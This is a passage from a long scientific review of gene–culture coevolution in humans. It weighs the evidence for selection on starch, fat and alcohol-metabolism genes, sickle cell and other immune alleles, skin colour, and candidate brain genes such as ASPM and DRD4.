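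Bolognini and colleagues therefore assembled the region from long stretches of DNA. They found 28 arrangements of the genes among 94 chromosomes, and used these as templates to work out the arrangements in people whose DNA survives only as short fragments. Among the 33 populations sampled, those that traditionally farmed had more copies of AMY1 than those that fished, hunted or herded.

They also analysed ancient DNA from West Eurasia (Europe and its Near Eastern neighbours). Among the 288 people with the clearest results, the share of chromosomes with extra amylase genes rose from about 12% to 86% over 12,000 years. Three methods gave average estimates of s between about 1.75% and 2.7%, and no simulation without selection produced as large a rise. Under the simple formula for one allele, the same rise needs an average advantage of only about 0.9% per copy. Estimates of s depend heavily on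 assumptions about population history and on how a model defines the advantage, so small differences in s between genes mean little.

The link with farming is plausible, but the timing matches only loosely. One of the methods places the strongest selection between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago, when farming was only beginning in the Near East and had not reached most of Europe. Another places the start of selection at about 9,000 years ago. Bolognini and colleagues date the first duplication to more than 279,000 years ago, long before farming, so early farmers already had a supply of useful variants.

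*High-coverage ancient genomes reveal divergent population histories and prehistoric starch-related genetic variation* describes two early inhabitants of Japan with about nine and ten copies of AMY1, more than many East Asians have today. High copy numbers existed there before rice farming spread through the islands, perhaps because people already ate a lot of starchy wild plants. The amount of starch people ate may have influenced copy number more than whether they farmed it.

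The benefit to the body is also uncertain. More amylase should release sugar from starch faster, but researchers have failed to replicate a reported link between AMY1 and body weight, and extra copies of the gene may increase tooth decay.

### Plant fats and the FADS genes

FADS1 and FADS2 encode enzymes that turn the shorter fatty acids found in plants into longer ones that the brain and other tissues need. Meat and fish already contain the longer ones. An allele that speeds up the conversion should therefore help people who eat mostly plants, and could be useless or harmful to people who eat mostly fish.

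In West Eurasia, Irving-Pease and colleagues estimate a selection coefficient of 1.26% for a variant in FADS1 and 1.38% for one in FADS2. The genes are neighbours, so these are probably two measurements of the same event. Akbari and colleagues also find strong evidence of selection in this region in a much larger sample of ancient DNA. The evidence for selection here looks secure, even though the similar signal in Native Americans was mostly an artefact.

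The timing partly supports a connection with farming. Much of the selection happened in farming populations before they entered Europe, and it continued after they arrived. But hunter-gatherers in the Caucasus, who may have eaten many plants, already had the same alleles at close to present-day frequencies. A plant-based diet is a reasonable explanation, but farming cannot account for the whole rise in frequency.

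### How the body breaks down alcohol

The liver breaks down alcohol in two steps. First, enzymes called alcohol dehydrogenases, one of which comes from the gene ADH1B, turn it into toxic acetaldehyde. Then another enzyme, from the gene ALDH2, turns the acetaldehyde into fairly harmless acetate. If acetaldehyde builds up, the drinker may flush, feel sick and have a racing heart.

The important allele of ADH1B speeds up the first step by changing one amino acid in the enzyme. *The ADH1B Arg47His polymorphism in East Asian populations* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2010) reports that the altered enzyme can break down alcohol up to 100 times as quickly. The allele can therefore discourage drinking, because acetaldehyde forms faster, which is unpleasant, and because alcohol may disappear sooner, which leaves less of it to act on the brain.

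ALDH2 has a variant, common in East Asia and rare elsewhere, that nearly stops the second step. The enzyme has four parts, and one faulty part can disable most of it, so even one copy of the variant removes well over half of the enzyme's activity. People with one copy often flush after a small drink, and those with two usually find alcohol so unpleasant that they hardly drink. The fast ADH1B allele alone is a milder deterrent, because normal ALDH2 can clear most of the extra acetaldehyde.

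Doctors prescribe disulfiram, a drug that blocks the breakdown of acetaldehyde, to produce much the same reaction and help people with alcoholism avoid relapse. Peng and colleagues point out that flushing is biochemically equivalent to the drug's effects and could also protect people from drinking too much.

### Rice, fermentation and their critics

Peng and colleagues propose that rice farming spread the fast ADH1B allele in East Asia. Rice gave people a regular supply of grain to ferment, and pottery residues show that people in China made fermented drinks from it about 9,000 years ago. If alcohol harmed health or led to addiction, people who drank less would have had more surviving children.

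To test the idea, they examined 2,275 people from 38 populations. The allele made up 98.5% of copies of the gene among Han Chinese in Zhejiang, on the south-eastern coast, but only 14% among Tibetans. They compared its frequency in 14 regions of China with the age of the earliest known rice remains there and found a correlation of 0.77. They also estimated that the allele is 7,000 to 10,000 years old, about as old as rice farming.

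Each of these findings has another possible explanation. With a correlation of 0.77, the age of rice farming accounts for about 59% of the variation between regions, but neighbouring regions share ancestors as well as crops. If farmers from the south-east happened to carry the allele and moved inland, its distribution could look much the same without any selection by alcohol.

The estimated date also depends on which variants are used. Those on one side of the gene suggest roughly 7,000 to 10,000 years ago, while those on the other side suggest 115,000 to 209,000. Peng and colleagues reject the older dates because DNA on that side rarely recombines (swaps segments between paired chromosomes), which makes their method unreliable there.

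The evidence for selection itself is much stronger. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation* compares models of the allele's history in Han Chinese from Beijing and gives a model without selection a probability of about one in 100 million. It gives a 78% probability to a new mutation that was useful from the start and 22% to an older allele that became useful later. Selection also varied across the region. Li, Gu and colleagues (2008), in *Ethnic Related Selection for an ADH Class I Variant within East Asia*, connect it with particular ethnic groups.

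Rice cannot be the whole explanation, because selection favoured the same allele in places where people relied on other crops. *Recent Selection on a Class I ADH Locus Distinguishes Southwest Asian Populations* reports separate selection in Southwest Asia, perhaps also around the time farming began. Its authors accept that the allele protects people against alcoholism today, but doubt that this protection was the reason for selection. They conclude that the specific cause is unknown in both regions.

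By tracking the fast allele's frequency in ancient DNA, Akbari and colleagues have since estimated an s of 2.3% for it in West Eurasia, more than twice the median for the variants they found. Selection this strong is compatible with the allele still being rare in most of Europe, because at 2.3% an allele takes about 270 generations, or 7,600 years, to rise from one copy in 10,000 to one in 20.

The new estimate strengthens the case for selection but doesn't show what caused it. West Eurasians had beer and wine, so alcohol in general remains a possible cause. But 2.3% is a large advantage to get from protection against alcoholism. If heavy drinking halved the number of surviving children a person had, each copy of the allele would have to lower a carrier's chance of drinking heavily by nearly five percentage points. That may be too large an effect for societies without distilled spirits. Alcohol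 could also have harmed people who were not addicted, for example by damaging babies in the womb. Or the allele may have spread for a reason unrelated to drinking, since alcohol dehydrogenases also process other substances.

The history of the ALDH2 variant is less clear. It is on a different chromosome from ADH1B, so selection on one gene is not evidence of selection on the other. A high frequency in one part of the world can also result from chance or migration. It is also uncertain whether the variant was an advantage overall. It makes people drink less but makes each drink more toxic, and carriers who do drink have a higher risk of oesophageal cancer. Where custom required everyone to drink, the variant might have done more harm than good.

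### Changing behaviour without changing a drive

If alcohol really was the cause, selection favoured alleles that made people consume less of a source of pleasure they had invented, because it harmed some of them. This is probably the closest that any well-studied single gene comes to a correction of human motives, but the alleles act in the liver. Carriers can have the same reward system in the brain as everyone else, with the same capacity to enjoy being drunk.

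Disulfiram shows that this is possible. A patient who takes the drug keeps the same genes and brain circuits, but expects to feel ill after drinking and so drinks less. The alleles have this effect from birth. Carriers either learn from a few bad experiences that alcohol makes them feel ill, or get less pleasure from it because less reaches the brain.

If an allele changed the drive itself, by making carriers less responsive to rewards in general, they should also care less about sugar or nicotine. An allele that acts only on the breakdown of alcohol should affect only drinking.

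Selection would probably favour the liver alleles over an allele that dulled the brain's response to rewards, because dulling that response could also weaken a person's interest in food, sex or company. Once carriers of the liver alleles drink less, they also have less to gain from a weaker desire for alcohol.

Contraception could have a similar result. An allele that made hormonal contraceptives cause severe nausea might spread because carriers would stop taking them and have more children, even though they wanted no more children than anyone else.

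The genes for digesting food have even less to do with motivation. The lactase allele hardly affects whether people choose to drink milk, and nothing suggests that extra amylase genes increased people's appetite for bread. If selection changed appetite or the response to rewards, it probably acted on many alleles at once, as may have happened with the falling scores for body fat and smoking that Akbari and colleagues report.

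### How the cases score

Here is how the cases compare on the criteria for a well-documented case of gene–culture coevolution.

| Gene | Allele and effect | Evidence of selection | Match with a practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LCT (milk) | Clear | Very strong, on several continents | Good for herding in general, poor for the amount of milk used |
| AMY1 and its neighbours (starch) | Clear effect on saliva, uncertain benefit | Good in West Eurasia | Moderate, with high copy numbers in Japan before rice farming |
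| FADS1 and FADS2 (plant fats) | Clear | Strong in West Eurasia, mostly an artefact in Native Americans | Moderate, because some hunter-gatherers already had the alleles |
| ADH1B (alcohol) | Clear | Strong in East Asia and West Eurasia | Suggestive for farming, unproven for alcohol |
| ALDH2 (alcohol) | Clear, with the largest effect on drinking | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Only lactase persistence comes close to meeting every criterion, and even there researchers disagree about why the allele was useful. The cultural cause is the least certain part of every case. Researchers can measure what an enzyme does and use ancient DNA to show that an allele spread, but they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as pottery and crop remains, to infer why its carriers had more surviving children.

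## Single-gene case studies: disease resistance and skin colour

Farming and herding changed the diseases people caught as well as the food they ate. The oldest example of an allele that may have spread as a result is the sickle-cell allele, S. One copy protects against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia, which was usually fatal in childhood before modern medicine.

### Why the sickle-cell allele stops spreading

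People with one S and one A copy (heterozygotes) do better than people with two copies of either allele, which geneticists call heterozygote advantage. An allele that always helps its carriers spreads until it has replaced its alternative, but S cannot replace A because children inherit two copies of S more often as it becomes more common.

Suppose that people with two A copies have a fitness of 1, people with one S copy have a fitness of 1 + s, and people with two S copies die before they have children. Let p be the frequency of S. The other copy in the same person is A with probability 1 − p, so the average fitness of an S copy is (1 − p)(1 + s). The average fitness of an A copy is (1 − p) + p(1 + s), or 1 + ps. S stops spreading when these two averages are equal, at

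p = s / (1 + 2s)

Shriner and Rotimi (2018), in *Whole-Genome-Sequence-Based Haplotypes Reveal Single Origin of the Sickle Allele*, used this formula to estimate the advantage of having one copy of S from its frequency. S made up 12% of copies of the gene among 504 people from five African populations, which implies an advantage of 15.8%. At that frequency, about 211 babies in every 1,000 have one copy of S and 14 have two.

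This advantage is many times that of the lactase allele. In Shriner and Rotimi's simulations, a new S allele that escaped early extinction took 87 generations, or about 2,400 years, to rise from a single copy to a frequency of 12%.

Medical data suggest a somewhat smaller advantage. *Resistance to malaria in humans* (Hedrick 2012) uses a study from the Gambia in which 66 of 510 children with mild illness had one S copy, compared with 7 of 619 with severe malaria. One copy therefore cut the odds of severe malaria by more than 90%. If malaria kills a tenth of the children who lack this protection, the advantage is about 9% and the formula gives an equilibrium frequency of 8% for S. For S to settle at 12%, malaria would have to kill about one in six unprotected children.

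Another allele of the same gene, C, is a better solution than S because it protects people with two copies very well and causes little illness. Using data from Burkina Faso, Hedrick calculates that C would replace both A and S within about 5,000 years if conditions stayed the same, raising average fitness by about 11%. But S spreads faster at first, because a new allele nearly always occurs in single copies and a single copy of S helps more than a single copy of C.

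### Yams, iron and mosquitoes

In *Anthropological Implications of Sickle Cell Gene Distribution in West Africa*, Livingstone (1958) sought to explain why the sickle cell gene, S, was common in some parts of West Africa but rare in others. Malaria was intense nearly everywhere from the Gambia southwards, so S should have been common throughout. Almost 25% of the Yoruba people tested in Nigeria had at least one copy, but only one of 148 Kru people in Liberia did.

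Livingstone's explanation was that the Kru and some of their neighbours had been forest hunters until recently, and that hunters in unbroken forest had little malaria. The region's main malaria mosquito, *Anopheles gambiae*, does not breed in heavily shaded water. The forest floor is dark, and its layer of rotting leaves soaks up the rain. After people cut down the trees, the soil loses this layer and hardens, so puddles last much longer. Villages add more standing water and a settled population for the mosquitoes to bite.

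Clearing the forest on a large scale required iron tools and a productive crop. Yams yielded more than twice as many calories per hectare as millet. Livingstone argued that yam growers with iron tools had spread west from Nigeria, taking S with them. In the Ivory Coast, yam growing stopped abruptly at the Bandama River. Among the yam-growing Agni and Baule to the east, 7 of 53 people had S, compared with 2 of 116 among the Bete and Bakwe to the west.

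In huts near a rubber plantation in Liberia, *Anopheles gambiae* made up 46% of the mosquitoes shortly after workers cleared the forest, and almost all of them by the 1950s. On another plantation, where brush had grown back along the streams, researchers found hardly any larvae except near a village.

The genetic part of the argument is harder to test, because the yam growers brought both the sickle-cell gene and the conditions that favoured it. Livingstone accepted that migration and intermarriage explained much of the gene's distribution. The claim that forest hunters had little malaria also rested on little evidence, mainly the testimony of one man who had lived among hunters in the Ituri forest of the Congo for 20 years. Worldwide, the match between the gene and malaria is good but uneven. Piel and colleagues, in *Global distribution of the sickle cell gene*, found a relatively strong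 relationship in Africa but could not establish one in Asia or the Americas.

### An allele older than farming

Estimates of the age of S now make it unlikely that farming brought malaria to Africa and that S appeared soon afterwards, as researchers after Livingstone often assumed. Shriner and Rotimi studied the DNA of 156 people with one copy of S and concluded that the mutation happened once, about 7,300 years ago, and not separately in several regions as many geneticists had believed. Institut Pasteur's *New research suggests earlier emergence of malaria in Africa* (2019) describes a study of 479 people from 13 African populations that dates the mutation to about 20,000 years ago. Farming became the main way of life in Central Africa only 4,000 to 5,000 years ago.

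Both dates depend on debatable assumptions. Esoh and Wonkam (2021), in *Evolutionary history of sickle-cell mutation*, point out that Shriner and Rotimi treated two copies of S as always fatal, although people with two copies have a relative fitness of about 0.2 where malaria is common. The other study treated the average frequency of S, 8.3%, as its equilibrium frequency, which is probably nearer 11%. Esoh and Wonkam think this makes S older still.

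Malaria may also have been a serious danger before farming. Colucci, Leonardi and colleagues (2026), in *Malaria shaped human spatial organization for the past 74 thousand years*, combined past climates with the habitats of present-day mosquitoes to map where malaria could have persisted in sub-Saharan Africa. The high-risk area was largest about 13,000 years ago, some 5,000 years before farming began there. However, the map shows where the climate suited malaria, not how many people caught it. Colucci and colleagues accept that settled life and larger populations could have increased infections.

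These dates fit a narrower version of Livingstone's argument, in which farming made malaria more intense and spread it further into the forest but did not create it. Esoh and Wonkam describe evidence that the deadliest malaria parasite separated from a gorilla parasite 40,000 to 60,000 years ago, but that more virulent strains emerged only after its numbers collapsed about 5,000 to 6,000 years ago. According to the Institut Pasteur, rainforest hunter-gatherers acquired S about 4,000 years ago, probably from farmers. The forest was changing at the time, because of the climate, clearing for farms or both. An allele with such a large advantage could have become common in the forest since then, however old it was.

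The influence may also have run the other way, with the spread of S making the shift to farming easier. A project in the database of MESA, an organisation that tracks malaria research, set out to test whether S spread among hunter-gatherers before farming and then helped people survive the malaria that farming made worse.

### Immune alleles that rose and fell

Akbari and colleagues used ancient DNA from Europe and the Near East to estimate when several alleles that affect immunity or disease risk became more common. The table gives approximate frequencies and dates.

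| Gene and present-day effect | Rise | Later change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TYK2, higher risk of tuberculosis | 0% to 9%, from 9,000 to 3,000 years ago (s = 2.3%) | Down to 3% since then (s = −1.9%) |
| HLA-DRB1, higher risk of multiple sclerosis | 0% to 16%, from 6,000 to 2,000 years ago (s = 4.2%) | Falling since then (s = −2.1%) |
| HLA-DQB1, higher risk of coeliac disease | 0% to 20% in the past 4,000 years (s = 4.4%) | No reversal reported |
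| CCR5, resistance to HIV | 2% to 8%, from 6,000 to 2,000 years ago (s = 1.2%) | No reversal reported |
| HFE, higher risk of iron overload | 1% to 5%, from 5,000 to 2,000 years ago (s = 2.7%) | Down to 4% (s = −1.3%, not significant alone) |

Earlier researchers had noticed that the TYK2 allele had become rarer and suggested that the decline began when tuberculosis became endemic in Europe. This is plausible, because more than 80% of people with two copies have clinically significant tuberculosis. When the allele had a frequency of 9%, fewer than one person in 100 had two copies. If the allele harmed only those people, they would need to have had about a fifth fewer surviving children than everyone else for its frequency to fall to 3% in 3,000 years. Tuberculosis could easily have had that effect, but it cannot explain why the allele became more common before the decline. Akbari and colleagues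 suggest that different infections were common at different times.

The multiple-sclerosis allele has a more disputed history. An earlier study found that it was already spreading among the Yamnaya, herders of the Eurasian steppe, and argued that their descendants carried it into northern Europe, where the disease is most common today. Akbari and colleagues found that selection began south of the Caucasus, among people without steppe ancestry, so life on the steppe cannot have been the original cause. They attribute the allele's higher frequency in the north mainly to stronger selection there after steppe ancestry had spread west, with an s of 11.1% compared with 6.1% in south-western Europe. But each estimate has a standard error of more than two percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

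The coeliac allele, an HLA variant, spread even though people with two copies are 19 times as susceptible to the disease. HLA genes help the immune system recognise microbes, so protection against some infection probably outweighed the harm. Identifying the infection, or even the variant that selection favoured, is hard because immune genes are packed closely together in this part of the genome.

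CCR5-Δ32, a variant of the CCR5 gene, lacks a short stretch of DNA, and people with two copies are completely resistant to HIV-1 infection. HIV is too recent to have caused the variant's spread. In 1998 geneticists dated its rise to the Middle Ages and proposed that it had protected people from the Black Death. Later estimates using better genetic maps put its origin more than 5,000 years ago, and the evidence for selection was no longer significant. Akbari and colleagues have since found significant evidence of selection, but most of the rise had happened more than a thousand years before the Black Death.

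The plague bacterium has been present in West Eurasia for about 5,000 years, so plague could still be the cause, but other infections could be too. Plague is a less likely explanation for the HFE allele, which some researchers had also linked to the Black Death, because the allele's frequency was already falling by the time of the plague epidemics of the sixth and fourteenth centuries.

### The Black Death and ERAP2

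The Black Death killed perhaps 30% to 50% of the population in the places it struck, so researchers have also looked for its genetic effects directly. Klunk and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of immune genes is associated with the Black Death*, compared DNA from people who died before, during and after the epidemic in London and Denmark. Their strongest candidate for selection was an allele near ERAP2, a gene that helps cells display fragments of microbes to the immune system. They estimated its selection coefficient (s) at about 40%, roughly ten times the value for the coeliac allele. In the laboratory, immune cells from people with the allele controlled plague bacteria better.

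Alison Barton and colleagues (2023) rejected these conclusions in *Insufficient evidence for natural selection associated with the Black Death*. They reported a technical error in the estimates of allele frequencies. After correcting it, they found that none of the four variants Klunk and colleagues highlighted passed the original study's thresholds. The excess of large changes in immune genes also disappeared under a more suitable randomisation test. Klunk's team replied that the excess remained after they changed their methods, and that ERAP2 was still the strongest candidate. A separate study of 275 medieval and later genomes from Cambridgeshire then found no unusual change in immune genes across the Black Death.

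The laboratory result shows how the allele could have helped people survive plague, but not that it spread. Selection during a single epidemic is also hard to detect with this kind of study. Even a selection coefficient (s) of 40% would raise an allele's frequency from 40% to only about 48% in one generation. If researchers compare 50 people from before an epidemic with 50 from after it, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, nearly as large as the change. An advantage of 2% that lasts 4,000 years is much easier to detect.

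### Lighter skin

Hawks writes in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that skin colour depends strongly on only about 25 genes. One is TYR, which encodes the enzyme that starts melanin production. Melanin is the skin's dark pigment. SLC24A5 and SLC45A2 encode transport proteins that affect how pigment cells make it. Each of these three genes has an allele that lightens the skin and is common in Europe.

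Akbari and colleagues found selection for lighter skin at nine places in the genome and probable selection at a tenth, and none for darker skin. They also combined the alleles that affect skin colour today into a single score, which moved towards lighter skin by 1.8 standard deviations over 10,000 years. SLC45A2 alone accounts for 52% of the shift, and the top ten places for 75%. Many smaller effects also contributed, as the evidence for selection disappeared only after the researchers removed the 79 most influential places.

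In 2015, Mathieson and colleagues examined 230 ancient Eurasians and found that all the early farmers they sampled from Anatolia already had the light-skin allele of SLC24A5. They concluded that it became common in Europe mainly because these farmers moved there. The light-skin allele of SLC45A2 was rare among early farmers and became common later, so selection within Europe better explains its spread.

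The usual explanation for this selection is vitamin D. Skin makes vitamin D when ultraviolet light reaches it, and melanin blocks some of that light. Hunters and fishers in the north could get the vitamin from food, especially oily fish, but cereals contain almost none. Once northern people lived mainly on grain, those with lighter skin would have made more vitamin D and been less prone to deficiency, which can deform growing bones.

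This would explain why most of the lightening in Europe happened so late. People had lived there for more than 30,000 years before farming arrived, so weak sunlight alone does not explain the timing. Akbari and colleagues, who call the hypothesis plausible, also found selection (s = 0.9%) for an allele near DHCR7 that raises vitamin D levels. DHCR7 affects how much of the vitamin's raw material is available in the skin, so this allele gives the hypothesis some support that does not depend on skin colour.

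The cultural explanation is still much less certain than the selection for light skin itself. Ancient DNA shows which alleles spread, but not how much vitamin D people had or whether a shortage left them with fewer surviving children. Farming spread together with new populations, clothing and diseases, any of which could have changed the advantage of light skin, as could attraction to lighter partners. A more demanding test would compare peoples at the same latitude who ate different amounts of fish.

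East Asia shows that light skin can evolve without farming. In *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, Barton, Rohland and colleagues studied 1,862 ancient people from the eastern half of the continent. They found that over the past 10,000 years selection there had often favoured the same alleles and traits as in the west, but skin colour was an exception. Most skin lightening in East Asians came before farming and the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago. The vitamin D hypothesis could still be right for Europe, because if East Asians already had light skin when they began to farm, a poorer diet would have left selection with less to change. But light skin in a farming population isn't evidence that farming caused it.

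### Large effects, uncertain causes and changing pressures

Most of these changes involve one allele, or a few, with a large effect on the body. These alleles can also affect survival directly. A child who dies of malaria at age two leaves no descendants, whatever the local customs about marriage or family size. A slightly stronger wish for status or children affects reproduction only through many later decisions, all of which culture influences.

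Strong selection on a single allele can still go undetected. Akbari and colleagues look for steady trends in allele frequency, but the frequency of an allele with a heterozygote advantage stops changing once it reaches equilibrium, even while the disease continues to kill. They found no trend in the main cystic fibrosis allele, for example, and think this kind of balance may have preserved it.

As with the genes for food and alcohol, researchers have to infer the cultural cause, here mostly from timing. Sickle cell is the strongest of these cases because Livingstone could explain physically how clearing land led to mosquito bites, but even that allele turned out to be older than the practice. For most of the immune alleles, nobody has identified the infection or the custom that spread it. Herding, denser settlement and long-distance travel all became more important in the same few thousand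 years, so timing alone cannot show which of them was responsible.

The dates are more informative about how long selection lasts. Selection on the TYK2 and multiple-sclerosis alleles reversed after 6,000 and 4,000 years respectively, and selection on an allele of SERPINA1, a gene involved in an inherited lung disease, probably reversed about 2,500 years ago. Akbari and colleagues chose the turning points by hand after seeing the data, which can make a reversal look clearer than it is, but earlier researchers had independently found the decline at TYK2.

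Broader evidence also indicates that selection has changed over time. If hundreds of alleles had kept advantages of 0.5% or more for tens of thousands of years, many would have completely replaced their alternatives in some populations but not in others. Geneticists find only a handful of such differences. Akbari and colleagues also estimate that about a third of the favoured alleles are roughly ten times older than their present rate of spread implies. Those alleles must have had a smaller advantage, or none, for most of their history.

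Studies that assume a constant selection coefficient (s) can miss selection that reverses direction. Hawks points out this weakness in the method of Akbari and colleagues. The TYK2 allele had an advantage of 2.3% per generation for 6,000 years, then a disadvantage of 1.9% for 3,000. Averaged over the whole period, this looks like a steady advantage of only 0.9%.

Reversals in selection after a few thousand years would matter even more for a polygenic trait. An immune allele with an s of 4% can go from very rare to common in that time, but in the earlier example with 1,000 alleles, 3,000 years of steady selection would raise the trait by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

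## Candidate-gene studies of brain and behaviour

From the late 1990s to about 2010, researchers looked for a single gene through which culture had changed how people think or what they want, as a behavioural counterpart to the lactase switch. Most of the evidence came from candidate-gene studies, which test whether a gene chosen in advance for what it does in the body is linked to a trait. The four best-known candidates were two genes involved in brain growth and two involved in signalling between brain cells, one for a dopamine receptor and the other for a serotonin transporter. None of the four has held up as a case of gene–culture coevolution.

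### Microcephalin and ASPM

People who inherit two broken copies of either the microcephalin gene or the ASPM gene have microcephaly, a condition in which the brain is much smaller than normal. In 2005 a team led by Bruce Lahn at the University of Chicago reported that a newer version of each gene, called the D allele, had recently spread by natural selection. According to Bower's *Genes tied to recent brain evolution*, the team had measured how common the two alleles were among 1,186 adults from 59 populations.

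The claim was exciting because of the alleles' estimated ages, about 37,000 years for microcephalin and about 5,800 for ASPM. These estimates were very uncertain, with a range of 500 to 14,100 years for ASPM. Lahn told HHMI, the medical institute that employed him, that the first date coincided with the emergence of culturally modern humans and the second with the spread of farming, cities and writing. He wondered whether genetic and cultural change had driven each other, but stressed that a connection with cognition was speculative.

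If the ASPM date was right, selection must have been extremely strong. To rise within 5,800 years from one copy among 10,000 people to the 40% found in Europeans, the allele would have needed a selection coefficient (s) of about 4.6%, slightly higher than that of the coeliac allele.

The case for selection rested on computer simulations by Lahn's team, who modelled several population histories without selection and found that none produced a pattern like the one in the real DNA. Currat (2006), in *Comment on "Ongoing Adaptive Evolution of ASPM"*, showed that histories with both population growth and geographical structure could produce such a pattern. When a population expands into new territory, a few people at the front leave many descendants, so an allele they happen to carry can become common without being useful.

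In a later comment on ASPM alone, Yu, Hill and colleagues (2007) compared about 19,000 letters of the gene with 2.5 million letters of real DNA from elsewhere in the genome, which other researchers had sequenced in the same way. ASPM did not stand out on any test. A young allele should also sit in a long unbroken stretch of DNA, because the reshuffling between generations has had little time to break it up. If the D allele were only 6,000 years old, the stretch around it should have extended for hundreds of thousands of letters in each direction, but it broke down within about 100,000. Yu and colleagues concluded that the allele was at least tens of thousands of years old. The D allele also makes up more than half of the copies of the gene among highlanders in Papua New Guinea, whose ancestors separated from those of Europeans about 40,000 years ago.

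Other researchers tested whether the alleles affected the brain. Science News' *Evolving genes may not size up brain* describes brain scans of 120 people, in which neither allele had a consistent relationship with brain volume. Dobson-Stone, Gatt and colleagues (2007) found no relationship in another sample. Lahn's own group then joined a larger study, *The ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM and Microcephalin* (Mekel-Bobrov, Posthuma and colleagues, 2007), which found no detectable association between the alleles and IQ among 2,393 people from five samples.

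Rushton, Vernon and Bons (2007), in *No evidence that polymorphisms of brain regulator genes Microcephalin and ASPM*, tested 644 Canadian adults and found no link between variants of the two genes and mental ability, head size or answers to a questionnaire about altruism. Only the altruism questionnaire concerned motivation. Rushton had long argued that racial differences in intelligence are partly genetic, so the team was unlikely to have overlooked a link.

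These samples could easily have missed a small effect. Rushton and colleagues calculated that their sample was large enough to exclude a variant that explained 2% of the differences between people, but they thought a typical variant explained 0.1%. Even a sample of 2,393 people gives only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small.

However, an effect too small to detect could hardly have caused the sweep that Lahn's team described. A study of 2,393 people would usually find an effect as small as about 1.2 IQ points per copy of the ASPM allele. If each copy added that much, people who scored 15 points above average would have needed over 50% more surviving children than the average person for s to be 4.6%.

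The choice of genes was also less sensible than it seemed. *Genes, Cognition, and Communication* uses microcephalin and ASPM to warn against inferring the causes of ordinary differences between people from the causes of a disorder. Disabling a gene can stunt brain growth even if the gene's common variants have no noticeable effect on the brain.

One unexpected association with ASPM has held up better. The D allele is rarer where people speak tone languages such as Cantonese, in which pitch changes the meaning of a word. *Tone and genes* (Dediu, 2021) reports that the association remains, though weakly, across 129 populations after adjustments for related languages and contact between neighbours. The same adjustments suggest that a similar association with microcephalin was a false positive. The paper also describes an experiment in which the ASPM allele predicted how well 426 Cantonese speakers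 distinguished tones, but this was a modest candidate-gene study and needs replication. If the effect is real, the gene slightly influences which languages are easy to learn, which does not suggest a change in motives.

### DRD4 and the urge to move

The gene DRD4 encodes a dopamine receptor in the brain. It contains a 48-letter DNA sequence that repeats between two and eleven times, most often four. The version with seven repeats, 7R, produces a receptor that responds less to dopamine. Early studies linked 7R with novelty seeking (a taste for new and exciting experiences) and with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Because dopamine helps people anticipate rewards, 7R came closer than either brain-size allele to being an allele for a motivational trait.

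Ding and colleagues proposed in 2002 that selection had spread the seven-repeat (7R) allele of the dopamine receptor gene DRD4, because the allele was unusual and young yet common. In 600 copies of the gene from around the world, 7R differed from the common four-repeat allele by at least six mutations or rearrangements, but seemed to be five to ten times younger.

Earlier researchers examined only about 6,300 letters of DNA around the DRD4 gene, too few to reveal a recent sweep. Naka, Nishida and Ohashi (2011), in *No Evidence for Strong Recent Positive Selection Favoring the 7 Repeat Allele*, looked much further along the chromosome in 194 people from Nigeria, Utah, Japan and China. The unbroken stretch of DNA around the 7-repeat allele was not unusually long. On one measure, 17% of equally common alleles in the Nigerian sample and 90% in the Utah sample had a signal of selection at least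 as strong.

In simulations by Naka and colleagues, the better test usually detected a selection coefficient of 2.5%, but detected one of 0.5% less than 30% of the time. The selected variants that Akbari and colleagues found in ancient DNA had a median coefficient of 0.86%, which is close to the lower value. Naka and colleagues' results therefore make a strong recent sweep unlikely, but their tests could easily have missed selection of ordinary strength.

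Chen and colleagues (1999), in *Population Migration and the Variation of Dopamine D4 Receptor (DRD4) Allele Frequencies*, compiled data on 2,320 people from 39 populations. Long versions of the gene, most commonly 7R, were more frequent in populations whose ancestors had migrated further (r = 0.85), perhaps because restless people did better in unfamiliar places.

A correlation like this can arise without selection, because populations that migrated together share ancestors and therefore alleles. Discover's *How the "fierce people" came to be* describes a reanalysis that accounted for shared ancestry and concluded that chance changes in allele frequency could not explain the pattern. That makes the finding harder to dismiss, but it doesn't identify the cause. If carriers of 7R were more willing to leave home, the allele would be common among migrants' descendants even if carriers had no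 more children than other people. The allele is also almost absent in Japan and China, although their inhabitants' ancestors also travelled a long way from Africa.

*Dopamine receptor genetic polymorphisms and body composition in undernourished pastoralists* (Eisenberg, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) looked directly for an advantage of 7R among the Ariaal, herders in northern Kenya who are chronically short of food. Some Ariaal had settled about 35 years earlier and taken up a little farming, while others of similar ancestry and culture were still nomadic. If 7R suited nomads, carriers should have been better nourished, compared with non-carriers living the same way, among the nomads than among the settled Ariaal.

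Among 65 nomadic men, the 20 carriers of the allele were on average about 2 kg heavier than non-carriers of the same height. Among 87 settled men, the 33 carriers were about 2 kg lighter. By a simple calculation, neither difference is statistically significant alone, and the result depends on the contrast between them. The allele was about equally common in the two groups, as expected so soon after they separated.

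Body weight is also, at best, indirect evidence about motives or the number of surviving children. Eisenberg and colleagues suggested several behaviours that might explain the difference, such as a reputation for unpredictability that deters livestock raiders, but they did not measure any of them. A few dozen carriers are too few to settle the question, and evidence linking 7R to behaviour would have to come from other studies.

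Studies with larger samples have not found a convincing link between DRD4 and novelty seeking. In 2002 Kluger, Siegfried and Ebstein combined 20 studies of the two, covering 3,907 people, and found an average effect close to zero. Some studies had linked the longer alleles with more novelty seeking and others with less.

The evidence on ADHD is more mixed. Combined results from candidate-gene studies suggested that 7R raised the odds of the disorder by about a third. But when Demontis and colleagues (2019) compared the genomes of 20,183 people with ADHD and 35,191 people without it, none of the 12 regions they linked to the disorder contained DRD4. A small effect of 7R remains possible, because genome-wide studies usually test single-letter differences in DNA, which may be poor indicators of the number of repeats.

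### Serotonin and collectivism

The serotonin transporter gene, SLC6A4, contains a stretch of DNA that helps control how much transporter the body makes. This stretch has a short and a long version, and the short version accounts for roughly 70% to 80% of copies in East Asia and 40% to 45% in Europe. In *Culture–gene coevolution of individualism–collectivism and the serotonin transporter gene* (2010), Chiao and Blizinsky compared the frequency of the short version in 29 nations with a survey measure of collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual, and found a correlation of about 0.7.

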